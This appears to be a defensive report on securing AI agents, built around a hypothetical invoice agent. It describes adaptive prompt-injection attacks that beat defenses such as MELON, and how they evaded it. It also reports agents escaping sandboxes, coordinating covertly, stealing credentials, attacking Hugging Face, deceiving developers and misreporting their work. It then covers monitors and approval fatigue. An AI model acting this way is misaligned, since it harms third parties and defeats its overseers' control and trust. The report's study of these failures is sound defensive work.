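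Their automated attacks worked as a loop. Software proposed some attack text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write better text. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defenses by hand. These are some of the results of the automated attacks on defenses against prompt injection:

| Defense | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
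|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted material | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to screen text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

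Known attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A developer who ran only those attacks would have thought all three defenses were nearly perfect.

An attacker can use knowledge of a defense to evade it, as the attack on MELON shows. MELON runs the agent a second time with only the instruction to summarize the material. If the agent still requests the same payment, the request must have come from the material. To get past this check, the automated attacker learned to write instructions that told the model to ignore them when it was summarizing.

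On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every scenario.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including plenty of computing power and, against the screening models, the screener's confidence score. A fraudster who sends the manufacturer one invoice gets no such feedback unless they have built a similar agent to practice on. The researchers tested the defenses on different tasks, so they also caution against ranking them by these percentages.

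The paper leaves open the possibility that better training could help. It notes that image recognition models became meaningfully robust only when researchers kept optimizing the attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used. GPT-Red follows a similar idea, so Astra's results partly answer the paper. A fuller answer would require someone to attack Astra with new methods and a large budget. OpenAI did test Astra against adaptive attackers that it had kept out of training, and Astra held up better than earlier models, but that test was about jailbreaks.

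*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which cites Nasr and colleagues' results, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The record so far supports this conjecture, but the paper does not prove it.

### Scope when nobody is attacking

UK AISI has also measured how often models break a test's rules without outside pressure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute gave five models hacking exercises with clear rules and an intended route to the solution. All five sometimes tried prohibited actions or shortcuts, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.6%, was no better than the older GPT-5.5, at 11.4%.

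OpenAI reports a large improvement with GPT-6 Astra. The tests below ran without the filters and monitoring that surround OpenAI's commercial products.

| Situation | What counted as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just refused a command | Retrying the command or getting around the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| An access error or warning blocks the way | Looking for another way past it | 64% | 19% |
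| A very hard ExploitGym task, with an easier forbidden target nearby | Mounting a substantial attack on the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board urges improper actions | Following its instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | Causing harm such as a data leak or unauthorized payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same work, with written rules on when to ask for approval | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |

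OpenAI built the tests that included refusals and warnings after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them. Astra also reported its work more honestly than GPT-5.6 Sol, which misrepresented what it had done on coding tasks four times as often. When its search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra did.

For the manufacturer, the office tests are the most relevant. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, but in 7.4% when it had the written approval rules. The rules lowered Astra's rate from 6.8% to 4.3%. A page of instructions therefore brought the older model almost to the newer model's rate without them. The rules did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which stayed at just over 4%. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke failures, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

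OpenAI estimated how Astra would behave in ordinary work by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each earlier conversation, had Astra take the last turn, and used another model to simulate the results of Astra's actions. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's turns, about one in 1,600 tasks, as something a user would probably object to strongly, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one case, when a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra looked for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, though it was flagged less often for most other behaviors.

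### UK AISI's simulated supply chain

Results from a different test support the opposite conclusion. UK AISI based the test on summer incidents in which agents attacked open-source projects. The agent has to solve a difficult hacking exercise on which earlier attempts have failed, and it appears to have internet access by accident. Other language models simulate everything the agent interacts with, so it can't harm anyone. The main concern is that it will attempt a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target uses.

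Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports findings that UK AISI published on September 28, 2026. A pre-release version of Astra carried out such an attack from start to finish in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. UK AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified a problem.

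Part of the increase may reflect skill, because these rates count completed attacks and an equally willing but less capable model would score lower. But Astra was certainly willing, which seems inconsistent with its perfect record on OpenAI's forbidden target. The two tests offered different temptations, and Astra's good behavior toward a planted flag evidently did not carry over to an open-source project.

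Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even after writing that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is little protection if the model accepts such a reply as approval. If the finance manager's out-of-office message says "Please go ahead with anything urgent," the invoice agent might treat it as approval for a payment.

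Astra misbehaved far less often when its instructions were clearer. In the results that OpenAI published on September 3, it misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, but UK AISI was still doing follow-up experiments at that point, so the later figure may come from a revised test. OpenAI reports that the instructions in the July incident with real networks also didn't say how agents could use the internet, and UK AISI considers this a possible cause.

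### The release that OpenAI shelved

On the day UK AISI published these results, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and communication with users.

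The decision shows that a developer can catch such problems before release and act on them, but the problems can also return in a later model. OpenAI had just described GPT-6.1's predecessor as much better at staying in scope, so a company that updates its agent's model can't assume that the new one will stay in scope as well as the old one did.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and adjusted which risky requests the model refuses. GPT-6.1 had problems with honest reporting, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with a weakness in the same area. If the invoice agent reports that it has cleared the backlog but omits the six invoices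 it couldn't match, the finance staff have no reason to look for them.

### Should anyone trust the model?

There are two positions on what to do with a safeguard that is good but unreliable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating every model as untrusted and using software outside the model to enforce dependable limits, for two reasons. First, ordinary language is ambiguous, so a model that decides for itself what the finance manager authorized will sometimes get it wrong. Second, a model can act differently when it repeats a task, and even one that always gives the same output for the same input can fail when an attacker changes a few words. A monitor that caps payments at $10,000 doesn't read the email, so the email's wording can't affect the cap.

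The opposing view is that a capable enough agent will find a flaw in any restrictions placed on it, so its aims have to be sound. OpenAI leans this way. It calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm from misalignment and writes, "There is no substitute for this." OpenAI was comparing alignment with monitoring, but the same worry applies to sandboxes and permissions.

A test that UK AISI published in December strengthens this worry. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company, with separate domains for corporate work, management and research. UK AISI did not plant a route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both obtained the target administrator credential in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15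 hours and cost $168.

UK AISI had told the agents to attack, so the test measures ability and not inclination. The agents also had an easier time than a real intruder might. Their cyber safeguards were off, no security staff responded, and one of Windows' protections was disabled. A mistake in the router's settings let them pose as machines inside the network and skip the first stage of the break-in.

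The systems side can treat that mistake as another faulty implementation, like the package service at OpenAI, and argue that a correct one would have held longer. The other side can reply that UK AISI had expert help building a hardened network and still got a setting wrong, so an ordinary company will too.

A better reply from the systems side is to limit what the agent can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker of the monitor itself, so everything the agent can reach has to withstand hostile use. That requirement is hard to meet for a whole corporate network, but much easier for a payment monitor that accepts only an amount and an account number.

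The paper's guarantees are also meant to hold whichever model a company installs, so they don't depend on the model's aims being sound. Supporters of alignment can answer that such guarantees cover only what someone thought to write down. A model with good judgment might notice that a supplier has gone bankrupt and hold back the deposit, while the monitor would let it through.

In practice, neither side relies on only one kind of safeguard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports designs such as CaMeL, in which a model plans and separate software authorizes each protected action. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Software should enforce the limits that the manufacturer can state precisely, such as the size of a payment. The manufacturer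 can't yet specify every way of hinting at a competitor's price, so it has to rely on the model to avoid doing so, or keep the price list away from the agent when it writes to suppliers.

### When a second layer helps

Suppose the manufacturer's model obeys 2% of malicious emails, and a separate screening model misses 5% of them. If the failures are independent, a malicious email gets past both with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

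Now suppose that 1% of these emails look like routine notices about company policy, and that the model and the screener always fail on them because neither was trained on anything similar. The model still fails on 2% of all emails and the screener on 5%, so testing each separately would give the same results as before. But of the 1,000 emails, all ten that look like policy notices now get through, and the other 990 add about 0.4 on average. The total is about 10.4, roughly ten times as many as multiplying the two failure rates suggested.

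In general, the chance that both layers fail is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(screener fails, given that the model failed).

In this example, the last term is about 52%, not 5%. Improving each layer separately also hardly helps. If the manufacturer halved both models' failures on the other 990 emails, the total would fall only from 10.4 to 10.1. The manufacturer would do better to find the shared weakness, or to add a check that doesn't have it.

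An attacker who discovers the weakness will make every email look like a policy notice, and then all 1,000 will get through. This is why adding more screening models did not solve the problem when Nasr and colleagues tested it. Their attacks got past the main model and the screeners together, often with text that did not look harmful. They still consider screening useful against unsophisticated attackers.

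A phone call to the supplier's number on file is a better second layer, because the person making it doesn't depend on the email. But if the agent is allowed to edit the supplier database, the same email can defeat both layers by tricking the agent into changing the phone number first, so that the employee calls the fraudster. The manufacturer has to look for anything that two layers both rely on, such as a database, a credential or an underlying model.

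### What tests can't show

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate, but only in situations like those in the test. If a model has no failures in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra never did so in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm this would do, which suggests a rate below 0.015% for that task with those instructions. Without the explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Neither figure is strong evidence of how Astra would behave in a different task, such as handling invoices.

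Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed these signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, but a model could recognize a test without writing that it had. Apollo saw written signs in about half of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence in either direction. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

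If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the result can be wrong in either direction. The model might behave well because it is being graded, which would make OpenAI's results too favorable. It might also attack a simulated project because the attack would harm nobody, which would make UK AISI's 29.2% too high. UK AISI can't dismiss the attacks on that ground, though, because models in earlier incidents described real systems as simulated and then attacked them. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of what OpenAI presents as better alignment could be a warning sign.

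Testers also tend to look for failures they have already seen. OpenAI added its forbidden target to ExploitGym after the Hugging Face break-in, and UK AISI built its simulation from the summer's attacks on open-source projects. Such tests are good for checking whether a known problem has gone away, but UK AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question". Before May 2026, few testers would have thought to check whether an agent missing a file would leave a note for other agents in a package service.

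## How can a security team notice and stop an agent that is going wrong?

Tests before deployment will miss some failures, so the manufacturer also has to catch the invoice agent going wrong while it works. A bad payment is hard to spot because it reaches the bank from the usual server with the usual credentials. Security alarms are often triggered by a login from an unfamiliar place or by an unfamiliar program, and an agent can pay the wrong supplier without either one occurring.

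### What to record

A bad payment usually differs from a legitimate one in how it relates to the agent's instructions and to what the agent read beforehand. The company should therefore record five things about each action, in a form that lets staff connect them.

| Record | Entry for the wrong $8,000 payment | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The finance manager's message, "Clear the backlog before Friday" | Whether anyone authorized the payment |
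| Material read | The supplier's email, its attachment and the agent's saved notes | Whether outside text influenced the agent |
| Tool call | The exact payment request, plus any requests the monitor refused | What the agent tried to do |
| Credential | The account, and which of the fifty copies used it | Which copy to stop and which access to withdraw |
| Result | The bank's own confirmation, not the agent's summary | What actually changed |

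The credential entry should identify a single copy of the agent. OpenAI's agents turned a package service into a message board and shared one credential for it, so a log of credentials alone could not have shown which agent left a note.

Refused and failed requests also belong in the log. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A log of only successful actions would have left out most of the attack.

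The agent must not be able to change the log or switch off whatever produces it. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own research network on July 19, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios.

Good records don't help if nobody connects them in time. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the break-in with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for links between them. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes the company's later account, the alerts' severity did not rise as it should have. The attack ran over a weekend, and nobody understood the whole attack while it was happening. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a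 responder within minutes on any day.

### Rules, reviewers and reasoning

Rules on actions, such as a payment limit or a list of approved payees, run quickly and take little computing power. They can also cover patterns, for example by raising an alarm when a monitor has refused the same agent several times. But they miss any harm that the people who wrote them did not foresee, such as a deposit to a bankrupt supplier.

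A reviewer model is a second language model that checks whether an action fits what the user asked for. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's Claude Code, a reviewer allows or blocks commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer system, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A rule against deleting jobs would also have stopped the agent from cancelling the right job, but a reviewer can block this particular deletion because the user never named the job and it might belong to someone else.

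Anthropic shows its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and it removes tool results because they might contain planted text. If the invoice agent asked to change a supplier's bank details, a reviewer like this should block the request because the manager only said to clear the backlog. But the reviewer can't tell where the agent got a piece of information, so an account number from a fraudster's email looks the same as one from the supplier database.

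Reading an agent's written reasoning can reveal a purpose that its actions hide. An agent that edits a purchase order to conceal a mismatch may write down why. OpenAI found that its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the graders in July. This check fails when the agent makes an honest mistake, such as misreading a decimal point, because it has no bad intention to write about. It also fails when the reasoning leaves out the real cause of the action.

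Here is how the three checks would probably do on some of the invoice agent's failures:

| Failure | Rules on actions | Reviewer model | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text leads the agent to change bank details | Catch it, if only staff may make the change | Catches it, since nobody asked for the change | May show that the agent is following the email |
| The agent splits an $18,000 invoice to avoid the approval limit | Catch it only if they add up payments | May notice two similar payments | Likely to show the purpose |
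| The agent edits a purchase order to hide a mismatch | Miss it, if the agent may edit orders | May notice that nobody asked for the edit | Likely to show the purpose |
| The agent reads "1.250" as 1.25 | Catch it, if the amount must match the order | Misses it without seeing the invoice | Looks sincere |

Anthropic regards checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary. Rules that flag certain actions can catch a model that conceals its reasoning, and reading the reasoning may reveal a model's intentions when its actions look harmless. A capable model may still find ways to evade any kind of monitoring.

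### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its check catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the check would flag nine harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones.

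- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes 84 hours a day, more than ten people's full-time work. Catching every harmful action would add only one true alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, since it would leave nine true alarms among about 100 false ones.

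The company could also check only high-impact actions, such as those that move money, change bank details or send files outside. Suppose there are 10,000 of these a day, and they include eight of the ten harmful actions. The same check would produce about seven true alarms and ten false ones, so about 42% of alarms would be real. Staff could deal with all the alarms in an hour and a half.

In exchange, the company would miss about three harmful actions a day instead of one, because two of them fall outside the high-impact group and are never checked. A security team can look for such misses by reviewing a random sample of what a filter lets through. OpenAI does this with 5% of the activity that passes its cheapest filter, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. In the invented example, a 5% sample of the low-impact actions would catch a harmful one about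 every 11 days and produce about 50 false alarms a day. A sample this small helps the team learn what the filter misses, but it would rarely stop a harmful action in time.

### Approval fatigue

A company could instead ask a person to approve each risky action. But people who see too many requests stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

Outside auto mode, Claude Code asks users for approval before it runs commands or changes files. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it reported that users approved 93% of these requests. The figure had risen to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some users avoid the requests altogether by switching off permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start this way.

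Most approval requests are for routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

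Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. These results suggest that a person will rarely catch what the reviewer model misses. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and real developers may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects.

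Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

The reviewer model also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's tests on its employees' work, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The review has two stages. A quick filter misses 6.6% of the harmful actions but flags 8.5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then rechecks the flagged actions, which removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through.

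A false alarm in auto mode usually causes little disruption. The agent receives the reviewer's reason for blocking the action and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate because it comes from about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

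BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that found a far higher miss rate. Its 128 scenarios were based on maintenance jobs such as restarting a service, with instructions that varied in how specific they were. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81%. Going by the published rates, 51 of those 115 never reached the reviewer, because Claude Code skips the review for actions it considers low-risk, such as editing files inside the user's project. The exact figures are uncertain because BestHub's page is a repost and a language model did much of the labeling. But they show that a filter meant to let harmless actions skip review can let harmful ones skip it too.

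Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The manufacturer could save its staff's attention for new bank details and large payments. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The difference suggests that people read more carefully when an agent asks bigger questions less often, although they may have just disliked some of the plans.

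### What to do when an alarm is real

Suppose the finance staff confirm that the agent has changed a supplier's bank details and sent $8,000 to a stranger. They should respond roughly in this order:

1. **Revoke the credentials.** The manufacturer can block the agent's access to the bank and the supplier database before anyone knows the cause. It also has to replace any keys that can create new credentials. On July 19, OpenAI agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to make themselves administrators again.
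2. **Stop related runs.** Other copies may share the same model, notes or instructions, so stopping one is not enough. Delay can be costly. OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read the 956 secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.
3. **Preserve evidence.** Staff should copy the logs, the emails the agent read, its saved notes and the exact model version before anyone cleans up. The credentials that linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's came from files that OpenAI had preserved.
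4. **Undo the changes.** The manufacturer should ask the bank to recall the payment, restore the supplier's record and delete any false notes. It should also look for changes nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, then rebuilt the whole cluster of machines in case they had left something else behind.
5. **Notify third parties.** The supplier and the bank need to know, as does anyone whose data the agent exposed. A company may not realize at first that it caused someone else's problem. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
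6. **Decide whether to withdraw the model.** If the agent overstepped without any outside influence, the manufacturer could go back to an older model or change vendors while it investigates. If a planted email caused the payment, another model might fall for it too, so tighter permissions may help more. Withdrawing a model also means finding every copy. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down the whole family of research models, but it later found another version and shut that down on July 29.

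### Warnings that nobody put together

OpenAI had at least three chances to realize what its agents were doing before they broke into Hugging Face.

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
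- On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the package service, and they blocked the flaw. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or why it mattered, and testing resumed two days later.

Together, the notes between agents and the unauthorized administrator account showed that the agents were helping one another get around their restrictions and would probably try again after a patch. Each finding looked less serious alone. Researchers who study model behavior might have seen the notes as an odd habit from training, and security staff might have treated the account as a flaw to patch.

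OpenAI does not say which team made the discovery in May or whom it told. The responders in June had seen the message board themselves, but what they knew did not reach the leaders of their own incident response. Poor communication between security staff and model-behavior researchers therefore can't be the whole explanation. Even after the break-in, OpenAI at first treated the problem mainly as a security issue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

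Outside security specialists were harsher. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, one of the research firm's advisers, as calling the oversight "nothing short of negligence". He argues that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting the package service but did not add enough monitoring to detect further attacks. Williams may be judging partly in hindsight, but OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behavior were not running on the tests in which the incident began.

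IANS recommends deciding in advance which unexpected behavior counts as an incident, and what staff must then do. The manufacturer could count any attempt by the agent to use an account it wasn't given, even if the attempt fails. The employee who notices the attempt then doesn't have to judge on the spot whether it's serious enough to stop the agent.

### OpenAI's monitoring and response plan

In August, OpenAI announced that monitoring software would read the reasoning and actions of its agents in far more of its training and testing. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must pause the activity.

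On June 27, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a similar alert would stop the test unless staff could show that nothing was wrong. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

The plan also addresses gaps between teams. It will list the behaviors that staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, which would have covered the notes in May. It will name the security and safety teams that must take part and specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

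By late October, the monitoring had four layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists in order of increasing depth:

- activation probes, which are small, cheap classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity;
- a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use;
- an investigating agent that can read the agent's whole history and run code to test what happened;
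- for sensitive work, an automated investigation that compares the agent's transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

The probes produce many false alarms, so the layers that take more compute check what they flag. NDTV Profit reports that the most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. OpenAI uses separate investigating agents for security and alignment. The security agent looks for incidents that require someone to step in, and the alignment agent looks for behavior worth studying.

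OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The technical report says agents regained internet access about three days before the break-in, so the 30 minutes are probably measured from a later escape on July 9. OpenAI has not published an independent check of the replay. It also designed the monitors after learning what had happened, so the replay was an easier test than catching something new.

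A real escape in September is better evidence. A model in training exploited a configuration mistake to reach the internet, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training continued. But one success doesn't show how many escapes the monitors miss.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. OpenAI had also promised software that could find and halt tests by type. That software appears to be Control Room, which OpenAI lists on its *Safety* news page and announced on November 9 as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads".

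### When the investigators' model refuses

Hugging Face also needed AI to investigate the break-in because it had too many recorded events to examine quickly by hand. Agents running on a language model helped its staff reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and Hugging Face says the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

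Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It ran the model on its own computers, which also meant that the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

The safeguards restricted only the defenders, because OpenAI had switched off its filters for the agents that attacked. Hugging Face has shared its experience with the providers, but it does not conclude that commercial models should have no safeguards. It advises other companies to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need one. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center note for security professionals, also recommends planning investigation tools with such refusals in mind.

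A manufacturer with one invoice agent may not want to maintain its own model for this purpose. It could ask its security contractor which model the contractor would use, and have the contractor test it on logs from an old attack. Someone should also check the model's conclusions against the original logs, because the conclusions of METR's model often reflected the agents' point of view.

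## Which failures should a security team plan for first?

The manufacturer can't set up every protection in the first week, so its staff have to decide which failures to prepare for first. The table lists eight that could plausibly affect the invoice agent. Most can have more than one cause.

| Failure | Likely cause | First visible sign | First protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
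| Hijacking through content | Attack | A request nobody made, such as new bank details right after the agent reads an email | Remove the permission to make such changes from any agent that reads outside material | False amounts and other lies in data the agent has to use |
| Excess permissions | Error by whoever set them up | A review finds access the agent has never needed | Remove it, and check permissions at every request | Misuse of permissions the job requires |
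| Leaked or shared credentials | Error, then attack | Activity that staff can't match to one copy of the agent | A separate, short-lived credential for each copy | Theft and use before the credential expires |
| Destructive mistakes | Error | Missing or altered records | Read-only access and tested backups | Payments and messages, which no backup can recall |
| Overreach beyond scope | Misalignment, often mixed with error | Refused requests, then attempts by another route | Limits outside the model, and a stop after repeated refusals | Overreach with permitted tools |
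| Unsafe add-ons | Attack, or a careless developer | New network connections after an update | A list of approved tools in fixed versions | Flaws in an approved version |
| Unplanned contact between agents | Misalignment or error | Notes in a shared folder that no task called for | No write access to shared places | Messages hidden in legitimate handoffs |
| Approval that has become routine | Human error, which attackers can exploit | Approvals within seconds and almost no refusals | Fewer requests, about bigger decisions | A convincing false explanation |

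Excess permissions should come first. They do no harm alone, but they make most other failures more damaging. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government cyber agencies, illustrates this with a procurement agent much like the manufacturer's. To avoid delays, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent produces. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions are logged as those of a trusted agent, so nobody notices for some time.

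The attack began with an unsafe add-on, but it would have achieved little if the agent's access had been more limited. Removing access that an agent never uses also takes little effort, and it helps against attacks, errors and misalignment.

The agencies add that a system that checks permissions only at startup may keep acting on an approval that no longer applies. An invoice agent given access to payroll for one job in March shouldn't still have that access in June.

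### Ranking by consequence

Once staff have removed the unused permissions, they can rank what the agent can still do. They should ask how much harm each action could do, whether they could undo it, and how soon they would notice. In rough terms:

net harm = (harm per day × days until someone stops it) − what the company can recover

The company should plan for changes to a supplier's bank details before it plans for a single wrong payment. A wrong payment of $8,000 should appear on the bank statement within days, and the bank may be able to recall it. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, and anyone can restore the old details in a minute. But until someone does, every payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account, including large ones that staff approve. The first sign may be a complaint from the supplier a month later.

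Sending the price list to a competitor also belongs near the top. The harm is hard to measure in dollars, but nobody can undo it and the company might never find out. An altered purchase order ranks lower if the database keeps earlier versions, and a mislabeled email comes last.

This ranking doesn't account for how likely each failure is. The company should use its own figures to estimate this where it has them. For example, if the agent misreads two invoices a month, staff can expect about two next month. They have no comparable figure for hijacking or overreach, because published rates come from tests under different conditions.

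It also leaves out the agent's motive, and a security team could object that motive is the best guide to whether a failure will recur. An agent that misread a decimal point will probably repeat the mistake only when a similar invoice arrives. An agent that edits purchase orders to hide mismatches may do so whenever it is under pressure and may try to get around any new control. Two incidents that cost the same could therefore need very different responses.

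The objection is right about what to do after an incident, but it doesn't help much beforehand. Anthropic could rerun its models and study their training, yet in September it withdrew an explanation of their break-ins that it had published in July. The manufacturer has to set its payment limits with less evidence than Anthropic had.

The company can still allow for bad motives when it estimates how soon it would notice a failure. An agent that hides its mistakes will take longer to catch than one that reports them. The company should therefore base its estimate on bank statements, suppliers' complaints and other records that the agent can't edit. If it would find a wrong payment in those records within three days, the three-day estimate holds even if the agent's reports are false.

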